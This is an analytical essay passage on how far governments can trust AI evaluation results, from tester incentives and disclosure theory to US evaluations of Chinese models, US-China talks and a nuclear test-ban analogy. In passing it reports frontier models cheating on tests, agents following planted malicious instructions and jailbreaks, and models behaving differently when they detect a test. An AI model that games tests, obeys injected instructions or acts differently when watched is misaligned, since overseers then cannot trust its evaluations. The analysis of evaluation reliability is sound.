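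AISI had evidence beyond the number of completed attacks. The first checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and these averages include progress made in failed runs. The newer checkpoint also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which the first had failed to solve. AISI was therefore probably right to call the newer checkpoint stronger, but a ministry that saw only "3 of 10" and "6 of 10" would have had much weaker evidence for that conclusion.

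Larger samples can settle some comparisons. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports cheating rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. If those runs were independent, the confidence intervals would be about 11% to 18% and 6% to 11%, and chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. But runs on the same task tend to have similar results, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

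### Which answer does the tester want?

Small samples also make it easier for a tester to report the result they want. Suppose a model's true success rate is 45%, and the tester runs three batches of ten trials but publishes only one batch. There is about a 60% chance that at least one batch has 3 or fewer successes, and about a 60% chance that at least one has 6 or more. A tester who wants either a low score or a high one can therefore often report it using only real results.

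A developer that wants to release a model quickly would like it to score low on tests of dangerous capabilities. But the same developer may also want to advertise the model's power, since a model that can break into networks can also find flaws for paying customers. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay written when OpenAI's o1 was new, argues that striking capability results suit developers. It argues that evaluators benefit too, because frightening findings get attention, and a 1% success rate makes almost as good a headline as 50%. The essay is commentary rather than measurement, but it fits some of what developers do. For example, OpenAI put the 99.9% score from ARC-AGI-3 near the top of its announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

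A national institute may also want domestic firms to look safe and capable. It could help them without falsifying anything, by using a plain harness when testing their models for danger and the firm's preferred harness when testing performance. CAISI has an official duty to guard American technology against foreign regulation. That gives outsiders a reason to ask whether it favours American firms, but it is not evidence that CAISI has ever skewed a result.

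A relying party therefore has to consider whether a particular tester would prefer the score on a particular test to be too high or too low. The general claim that developers have an incentive to lie is too crude to help much with this.

### When silence is informative

A well-known argument in economics implies that a government should assume the worst if a developer publishes nothing about a dangerous capability. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) consider sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it at no cost. The sellers can stay silent, but they can't lie.

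Suppose five developers' models succeed in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of attacks in the same test, and each developer wants to look as safe as possible. If all stay silent, a sensible government assumes the average, 50%, for each of them. The developers at 10% and 30% then do better by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 70%, so the developer at 50% publishes too. That leaves an average of 80%, so the developer at 70% publishes. Only the developer at 90% stays silent, and everybody can infer from its silence that its model has the highest success rate.

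The argument depends on disclosure doing a developer little harm. Suppose that publishing does as much harm as looking 25 percentage points more dangerous, perhaps because the details would help competitors or attackers. The developer at 10% still publishes, since doing so makes it look 40 points safer. The average among the others is now 60%, so the developer at 30% would look 30 points safer and publishes too. The remaining three average 70%, so the developer at 50% would look only 20 points safer, which is not enough to outweigh the harm. All three stay silent, and a government can't tell the one at 50% from the one at 90%.

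Disclosure also has to be checkable. If a developer can publish any number without fear of contradiction, the one at 90% can claim 10%, and the reasoning fails. The audience must also know that there is something to disclose. AISI's silence about a model, for instance, may only mean that AISI never had access to it.

Contracts can make published results harder to interpret, as in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. The post includes embarrassing material about cheating,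 which suggests that OpenAI didn't use the review to protect its image. But if OpenAI did block a report, the public probably couldn't tell that an evaluation had taken place.

### When nobody can check the words

When lying carries no penalty and nobody can check a safety claim, the claim is what economists call cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel concluded in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can carry information, but only as much as the speaker's and listener's shared interests allow.

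Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the developer knows where. The government wants to set restrictions at exactly the level of danger, while the developer wants them slightly lower, by 0.1. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual level of restriction and the level it wants.

Suppose the developer wants restrictions set 0.1 below its model's danger level. If the government believed exact figures, the developer would always subtract 0.1 from the true one. The government would learn to add 0.1 back, the developer would subtract more, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. Vaguer reports can stay credible, and the best the two can do is use two messages, "low" for danger below 0.7 and "high" for anything above. The government responds to each message by setting restrictions at the middle of its range, which is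 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A developer whose model sits exactly at 0.7 wants restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. Below 0.7 it prefers "low" and above 0.7 it prefers "high", so it tells the truth.

In general, if the two sides' ideal restrictions differ by *b*, they can sustain *n* different messages only when 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is less than 1. When *b* is a quarter or more, they can sustain only one message, so a government learns nothing from hearing it.

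"Low" in this example covers 70% of all cases, including some rather dangerous ones. The developer can use the word truthfully, but a government that took it to mean "close to zero" would badly misread it. An institute whose aims are very close to the listener's can convey much more with the same words. This is a legitimate reason for Britain to learn more from an American statement than China does. Real developers also risk their reputations and, in some places, fines, so their statements are rarely as free of consequences as the theory assumes.

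### What a "safe" report is worth

Bayes' rule quantifies these doubts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, so the risk before any test is 20%. A test gives the right answer for 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones.

If the tester is honest, 20 of the 200 dangerous models get a "safe" report by mistake, and 720 of the 800 harmless ones get one correctly. Of the 740 models reported "safe", 20 are dangerous, or about 2.7%, compared with 20% of all 1,000 models.

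Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the tester would say "safe" regardless of the result. Of the 200 dangerous models, 60 get a "safe" report automatically, and 14 of the other 140 get one because the test wrongly clears them, making 74. Of the 800 harmless models, 240 get one automatically and 504 get one because the test correctly clears them, making 744. The risk after a "safe" report is therefore 74 out of 818, or about 9%. The report is still useful, since that is less than half the original risk, but the risk is more than three times what it would be after a "safe" report from an honest tester.

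Replacing this test with a perfect one would lower the risk only from 9% to 7% if the tester kept the same 30% chance of reporting "safe" regardless of the result. Keeping the imperfect test but removing that 30% chance would lower the risk to 2.7%. A government that doubts a tester's motives should therefore care more about who controls the report than about improving the questions.

A "dangerous" report implies a risk of about 69%, whether it comes from the honest tester or the one who sometimes says "safe" regardless of the result, because neither says "dangerous" without a result to support it. The reverse is true of a developer that wants to advertise its model's power. If it has a 30% chance of saying "dangerous" whatever the test shows, its warning implies a risk of only about 39%, while its "safe" reports remain as reliable as the honest tester's. It is hard to say which case OpenAI's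 Critical rating for Astra resembles, because the rating brings restrictions that cost OpenAI business but also publicizes how powerful the model is.

The weakness of this calculation is that nobody can directly measure the 30% chance of an automatic "safe". If that chance were 10%, the risk after the report would be 5%, and if it were 50%, the risk would be nearly 13%. People who distrust a tester to different degrees can therefore reason well and still reach quite different conclusions from the same report.

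### When random rechecks deter misreporting

A relying party may be able to change the incentives instead of guessing at them. Suppose that a tester gains *G* by misreporting, that somebody rechecks a report with probability *r*, that a recheck exposes a false report with probability *d*, and that exposure costs the tester *F*. An honest tester gains nothing and loses nothing. A dishonest one can expect to gain *G* − *rdF*. Misreporting doesn't pay when

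*r* × *d* × *F* > *G*.

If the penalty for a false report is ten times the gain from it and a recheck always exposes it, rechecking slightly more than one report in ten is enough to make false reporting unprofitable on average. This makes rechecks attractive to governments with little testing capacity, because they could share the cost of rechecking a few results properly. The tester must not know in advance which reports will be rechecked, or it could report honestly only on those.

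A high *d* is hard to achieve. Suppose a tester reports 3 successes in 10 for a model that actually succeeds 60% of the time, and the checker also makes ten runs. To reject the original result in a one-sided exact test at the usual 5% level, the checker needs at least 8 successes. A model with a 60% success rate reaches 8 only about 17% of the time. With the same tenfold penalty, somebody would now have to recheck about 60% of reports. With a fivefold penalty, even rechecking every report would not be enough. More runs per recheck would help, as would complete records of the original runs, which might show that the tester had left some out.

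Raising the penalty instead is risky, because a recheck sometimes rejects an honest report. If it does so with probability *f*, an honest tester also faces an expected penalty, and the condition becomes *r*(*d* − *f*)*F* > *G*. A checker using a different harness could easily have a high *f*. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, a checker using the Standard harness could have accused an honest tester of inflating Astra's score by 37 points.

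Someone must also be able to impose the penalty. The European Commission can fine a developer, but a ministry in Nairobi can't fine AISI or OpenAI, and can threaten little more than to stop believing them.

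## What happened when one government tested a rival's models?

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of China's leading developers, make open-weight models, so CAISI can test them on hardware it chooses without the companies' agreement. CAISI published three reports on such models between September 2025 and May 2026. The reports show what a government can learn about a rival's models without asking, and how much the results depend on choices the rival had no say in.

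### From "adversary AI" to a table of scores

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model.

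The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material AI agents were working on, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents running on American frontier models. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in answers from DeepSeek's models as in answers from the American models.

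Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the tests as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates". A Chinese reader could understandably have stopped reading there. The testers work for Lutnick's department, and the president's AI Action Plan had told them to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, had a drier tone than the previous report. It covers a Moonshot model that CAISI called the most capable from any Chinese developer at the time of its release. Kimi scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, a mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40.0%, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English.

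NIST published the scores with its own summary, so readers can check the summary against them. NIST calls Kimi "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software flaws, Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. "Modest" is a defensible description of the two results together, though a more generous writer would have used a stronger word.

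CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives scores on nine benchmarks and concludes that the model trails the American frontier by "about 8 months".

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
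| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

### How CAISI turned scores into months

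Benchmark percentages don't measure time, and there's no obvious way to combine them across benchmarks, since 5 points on an easy test may mean less than 5 points on a hard one. To address this, CAISI borrowed from item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty at the same time.

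CAISI used the simplest version, in which a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)).

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the model succeeds half the time. As ability rises above difficulty, the probability of success climbs towards 1. CAISI could not observe *θ* or *δ* directly, so it looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fit its large grid of results for each model on each task. It weighted the five domains equally, and did the same for the benchmarks within each domain.

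It then put the abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a given task. The ratings below are CAISI's. The last two columns are calculated from those ratings, for a task DeepSeek V4 solves half the time and a harder one it solves one time in ten.

| Model | Rating, with 95% interval | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 93% | 58% |
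| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 50% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 43% | 8% |

To convert ability ratings into a lag in months, CAISI plotted each model's rating against its release date and fitted one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models for this step, more than its score table covers. V4's rating was about the same as that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier, and the Chinese line as a whole is about eight months behind the American one.

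The statistical error in this estimate is small. If the best American rating rose from about 800 to 1260 in eight months, it gained nearly 60 points a month, so the 28-point margin of error on V4's rating equals about two weeks of progress. But that margin doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of tasks or formula. The formula gives each model a single ability score, which doesn't describe V4 very well, because V4 beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but loses to it badly on hacking.

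### Did the choice of tests decide the answer?

According to NIST, DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, on the benchmarks in the company's own technical report. On CAISI's benchmarks, it matched a model that was eight months old. Both sets of results can be accurate because they come from different benchmarks.

The difference comes from three of the nine benchmarks and from how the scores are weighted. In the score table, V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On the other six benchmarks, V4 averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%, which is roughly what DeepSeek claimed. A plain average of all nine scores puts V4 about 5 points behind. CAISI's weights average within each domain first, which widens the gap to nearly 8 points because the three mathematics tests together then count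 for no more than the one hacking test.

CAISI's explanation is that two of those three tests are held out, so no developer could have trained on them. PortBench, which CAISI built and hasn't published, requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another language. The ARC Prize foundation keeps its semi-private puzzles from the public, though NIST concedes that a few outsiders may have seen them. A model that does well on public questions and badly on secret ones of the same kind was probably trained on the public ones. A critic can answer that these tests also require different skills from a mathematics exam, and that V4 may simply be weaker at long practical tasks. The published scores are consistent with both explanations. The difference hardly matters to a government worried about cyberattacks, because V4 is worse at the relevant work either way.

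DeepSeek can't check the PortBench result because it has never seen the questions. A suspicious Chinese engineer might also point out that OpenAI has an opportunity to keep the questions and train on them, while DeepSeek doesn't. CAISI can run V4 on machines DeepSeek doesn't control, but to test GPT-5.5 as an ordinary customer would, it has to send the questions to a service that OpenAI runs. Nothing suggests that an American developer has kept such questions and trained on them.

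The 32% hacking score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the statistical model to predict the results on the rest. CAISI also capped every model at a million weighted tokens per task on this test and on PortBench, so the scores may be too low, as with AISI's capped tests.

CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which is a good check that it had set the model up correctly. It also says that it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. That would prevent it from dropping a benchmark because V4 did well on it, but not from starting with benchmarks on which earlier Chinese models had already done badly. Outsiders also have to take CAISI's word for the commitment unless it made the list public beforehand.

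The Kimi report is better evidence because CAISI used different cyber tests for it. A Chinese model again came close to the American ones on knowledge and mathematics but fell well behind on most of the hacking tests, so one odd benchmark can't explain the pattern.

Anyone with enough computing power can also download V4 and rerun the public tests. A French university or a Beijing laboratory could do this without permission from the US government or DeepSeek, and could publish an embarrassing correction. CAISI would therefore take a real risk by misreporting V4's score on GPQA-Diamond, much greater than the risk of misreporting its PortBench score. Outsiders can't check AISI's Zero Energy result in this way.

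The evidence about CAISI's motives is mixed. The 2025 release and Lutnick's remarks gave strong reason to expect a hostile tester, and CAISI reported that year that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best. But in 2026 it reported that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. An agency that only wanted to flatter American firms would have left that out. CAISI had also measured the American lead at eight months, while President Trump put it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

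The greater worry is who decides what CAISI publishes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its evaluation reports while they implemented the president's executive order on AI. Even if every number in the three reports is right, a party relying on them would want to know whether officials withhold results they don't like.

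### Why other testers find a shorter lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models are about four months behind the frontier, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight. AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. These differences don't necessarily mean that any of the estimates is wrong.

The estimates from CAISI, Epoch and AISI measure different gaps. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch compares open models with the best of any kind, and some open models are American, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. The best open model must be at least as good as the best open Chinese one, so on the same tests open models can't lag further behind than open Chinese models do, and they may well lag less. AISI's figure covers only cyber, which counts for a fifth of CAISI's. The estimates also have different dates, and one strong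 release can cut a lag by months.

A small gap in benchmark scores may mean that China has caught up, or that the tests have become too easy to show a difference. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the top Chinese models were only about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from about 9% in May. But scores bunch together near the top of a test. On the three mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's table, V4 is within 3 points of GPT-5.5, a model that CAISI rates 460 points higher.

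CAISI's figure also leaves out models that the public can't get, which matter for security. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest American hacking model of April 2026, was therefore not in the comparison. With such models included, the gap between the two countries' laboratories may have been more than eight months, or less than that if Chinese developers were also withholding models.

### What Beijing can't check

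China has no equivalent way to test an American model that matters to it. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares the model with selected defenders, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July, none of them Chinese. A change of policy looks unlikely. Even MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour cooperation with China, would keep access to American models off the agenda, and they quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive".

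If Beijing says that a new DeepSeek model can't design a pathogen, or that its safeguards hold, CAISI can download the model and test the claim. Chinese officials can't download a closed American model, so they can only decide whether to believe Washington when it makes the same claim.

The American advantage is limited. Neither government can test the other's unreleased models, and once CAISI can download a Chinese model's parameters, so can everyone else. If CAISI then found something alarming, nobody could recall the copies. The advantage also lasts only as long as Chinese companies keep publishing the parameters of their best models. A developer that wanted to avoid more unflattering reports from Washington could sell access instead, and CAISI would then see about as much as any other customer.

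Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that the China National Vulnerability Database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the product. Americans are likely to greet that finding much as the Chinese greeted Lutnick's. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, lists the episode alongside American scrutiny of Chinese products as part of one worrying cycle.

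Chinese objections to American assessment are mostly about who sets the terms. After American officials accused Chinese firms of copying capabilities from leading American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, China's commerce ministry complained of double standards and "AI hegemonism", Xiao writes. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts the exchange of model-evaluation methods but says China won't be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Her remarks appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a survey of expert opinion by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. CAISI's lag figure is an obvious example of what she objects to, since an American agency chose the tasks, the weights and the formula.

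### China's own tests

China also tests frontier models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers many of the dangers that Western testers look for, including cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception and self-replication. Concordia AI had helped write the underlying framework. The researchers set two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. For most models, the researchers also couldn't rule out that they had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

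Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that the Chinese team had found much the same things as Western researchers. This is some evidence for the team's findings, because Anthropic has little reason to flatter a Chinese state laboratory. But the agreement is only about the general picture. Two laboratories that ask different questions and use different test harnesses can both report "some cause for concern" without confirming any of each other's scores.

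The Asia Society argues that China still has no body with clear authority to judge frontier risks, and that the United States is only somewhat better off. In both countries, it says, the people who can test models are not the people with the power to make decisions. CAISI is the best-qualified American counterpart for a Chinese laboratory, but the pairing is awkward because CAISI also writes the reports on how far behind Chinese companies are.

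Sheehan (2026) points out in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that Chinese regulators have years of practice with mandatory registration and testing of models, though their initial focus was controlling information. A Chinese official who says "we tested it" may therefore mean that the model avoids forbidden political topics, and an American could not learn from that whether the model can hack into a hospital's computer systems.

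### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. The previous attempt, a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little, though later that year Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Accounts differ on what went wrong in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats, while the Asia Society thinks generalists filled both delegations.

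The new talks began in New York in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the US proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for incidents and to hold another exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump added, of American AI, that he was "not looking to open it up".

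Testing became part of the public plans on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" at Shenzhen. This is the closest either government has come to publicly addressing the problem of believing each other's results.

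Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account promised greater cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes no major breakthrough. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says nobody has announced what the guardrails will contain or when the two sides will negotiate them.

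Bessent did name one concrete result, an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. In the official Chinese wording, as given in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says more generally that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An unwritten promise with no means of checking it is close to the cheap talk of the economists' models, although the two presidents may both want to keep it for their own reasons.

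It is less clear what happened to Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices. Officials may have discussed it in Shenzhen without saying so, but they haven't announced a shared test, a working group or a date for one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the experts think the two sides could do

Experts in both countries want something like Bessent's plan, and few expect more. Xiao sees room for agreement on evaluation methods and on what testing developers should do before release, and proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly. She also wants safe places for researchers to meet, because some now fear that taking part could keep them from getting a visa later. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to swap testing protocols without bargaining over them. At a Brookings Institution event in October, James Andrew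 Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not the right model, partly because the data needed for such negotiations don't exist.

Sheehan calls his version "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own models safer for its own reasons and tells the other how it tests them. He doesn't think this requires trust. The Americans can't take Chinese officials' word that they are serious about a risk, but they can often tell from an hour of technical conversation whether anyone has thought hard about it. He wants the talks to cover how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, which is a problem for laboratories in both countries.

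The objection is that a good test for a dangerous skill can also serve as a guide to building it. Sheehan's answer is to share a technique when it adds much more to safety than to capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to have one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. That seems right in principle, but nobody can measure either percentage that precisely, and the security agencies on each side will tend to assume the worst about the gain in capability.

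Exchanging methods would also not resolve most doubts about motive. Even if CAISI explained PortBench to the Shanghai AI Laboratory in detail, the Chinese side still couldn't tell whether OpenAI had run an equally sensible test on its next model, or had reported what it found.

With open-weight models, rivals could go a little further without giving up any secrets. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could download the same copy of V4 or gpt-oss, run the same public test and compare their scores, much as nuclear rivals once compared their instruments. If the scores differed, the two teams could check the harness, the token limit and the scoring rule, and neither could blame a doctored model. This would show each side whether the other can measure properly, though it would prove nothing about the closed models that worry Beijing most. It needs no concession on chips or on access to American models.

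Zhu Feng of Nanjing University would probably advise against expecting even that soon. He called Shenzhen the friendliest of the year's meetings between Trump and Xi, and said "we need not harbour excessive illusions" about what summits can change. Days before the meeting, the US government had tightened its restrictions on the technology that Chinese companies need to build AI.

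## How did nuclear rivals come to accept each other's measurements?

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests of nuclear weapons to a yield of 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons. The two countries did not ratify the treaty for 16 years. Both pledged to respect the limit, but by the 1980s the American government was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking it.

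The United States had its own measurements of Soviet nuclear tests, which put it in a better position than a ministry that has to rely on someone else's AI evaluation. A large underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and instruments outside the Soviet Union recorded the shaking. The dispute was over how to convert those recordings into kilotons. Similarly, METR derived three very different time horizons from one set of runs.

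### From a tremor to a yield

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for Congress, explains the method. Seismologists usually start with the P wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the deep Earth and arrives first. They calculate its magnitude as

*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *B*,

where *A* is the size of the ground's movement in nanometres, *T* is the length of one cycle of the wave in seconds, and *B* corrects for distance. They then average the results from many stations. One extra unit of magnitude means a wave ten times as large.

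To get from magnitude to yield, they need explosions whose yield they already know. These lie close to a line:

magnitude = *a* + *b* × log(yield in kilotons).

Here *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and *b* is how much the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold.

American seismologists knew the yields of their own tests, most of them in Nevada, and of some French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that passes the wave on strongly. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give these constants from earlier research:

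| Test site | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 |

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal maximum. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082. An analyst who uses the Nevada line to estimate the yield solves 6.082 = 3.92 + 0.81 × log(yield), which gives a logarithm of 2.669 and a yield of about 467 kilotons. The legal test therefore appears to be more than three times the limit. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives slightly different constants, which put the same bomb at about 420 kilotons.

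American officials knew about the geology, so they subtracted a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes before using the Nevada line. The argument was about how much to subtract. With the constants in the table above, the same 150-kiloton test reads as follows:

| Correction subtracted | Apparent yield |
|---|---|
| 0 | 467 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 199 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |
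| 0.5 | 113 kilotons |

An error of a tenth of a magnitude unit makes the estimated yield too high or too low by about a third. If Washington had subtracted 0.5, the Soviet Union could have tested a bomb of about 204 kilotons that would have been measured as 150. It was therefore reasonable to be cautious about raising the correction.

The evidence for a large correction was good, though. Some seismic waves travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. When seismologists compared explosions with equal surface waves, the P waves from Nevada were 0.3 to 0.4 units weaker than those from the Soviet site. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity also pointed to hot rock under the western United States. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, government scientific panels repeatedly recommended a larger correction over about a decade, and the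 government raised it several times. But the constants in the official U.S. formula were secret, so neither the Soviet Union nor independent seismologists could check the government's calculations.

### Was the Soviet Union cheating?

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues for suspicion. It calls any assumption about the bias "at best an educated guess", but correctly points out that explosions at one site share the same bias, so analysts can compare them with each other accurately without knowing it. About two years after the signing, the largest explosions at the Kazakh site became markedly bigger. If the earlier ones had been at the limit, the later ones must have been above it.

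But nobody knew that the earlier tests had been at the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the site had shown a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. With a low bias correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit. A country that obeys the treaty but tests right up to the limit should have a record like this, because random error will push the estimates for about half of its 150-kiloton tests slightly over.

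The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to favour Moscow. It analysed the whole distribution of Soviet yields, and its verification chief, Milo Nordyke, told a Senate committee on 26 February 1987 that the pattern was consistent with compliance. Twelve days later the president reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed such claims on a failure to allow properly for the geology.

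Officials also described the uncertainty in a way that made cheating sound easy. The Defense Department told senators that the seismic method had a "factor-of-two" uncertainty, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" be as large as 300. A factor of two means that the true yield has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate, with the extremes unlikely. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton explosion would be measured at 150 or less under one time in 40. The chance of this happening in two tests out of two is about one in 1,600, and in three out of three about one in 64,000.

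Those odds hold only if the errors are random. A wrong bias correction shifts every reading in the same direction, and a cheat who knew about it could exploit it repeatedly. Adding more stations wouldn't correct the shift. Combining independent methods wouldn't either, although it reduces random error (three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5). Somebody had to measure a Soviet explosion of known yield to remove the shift.

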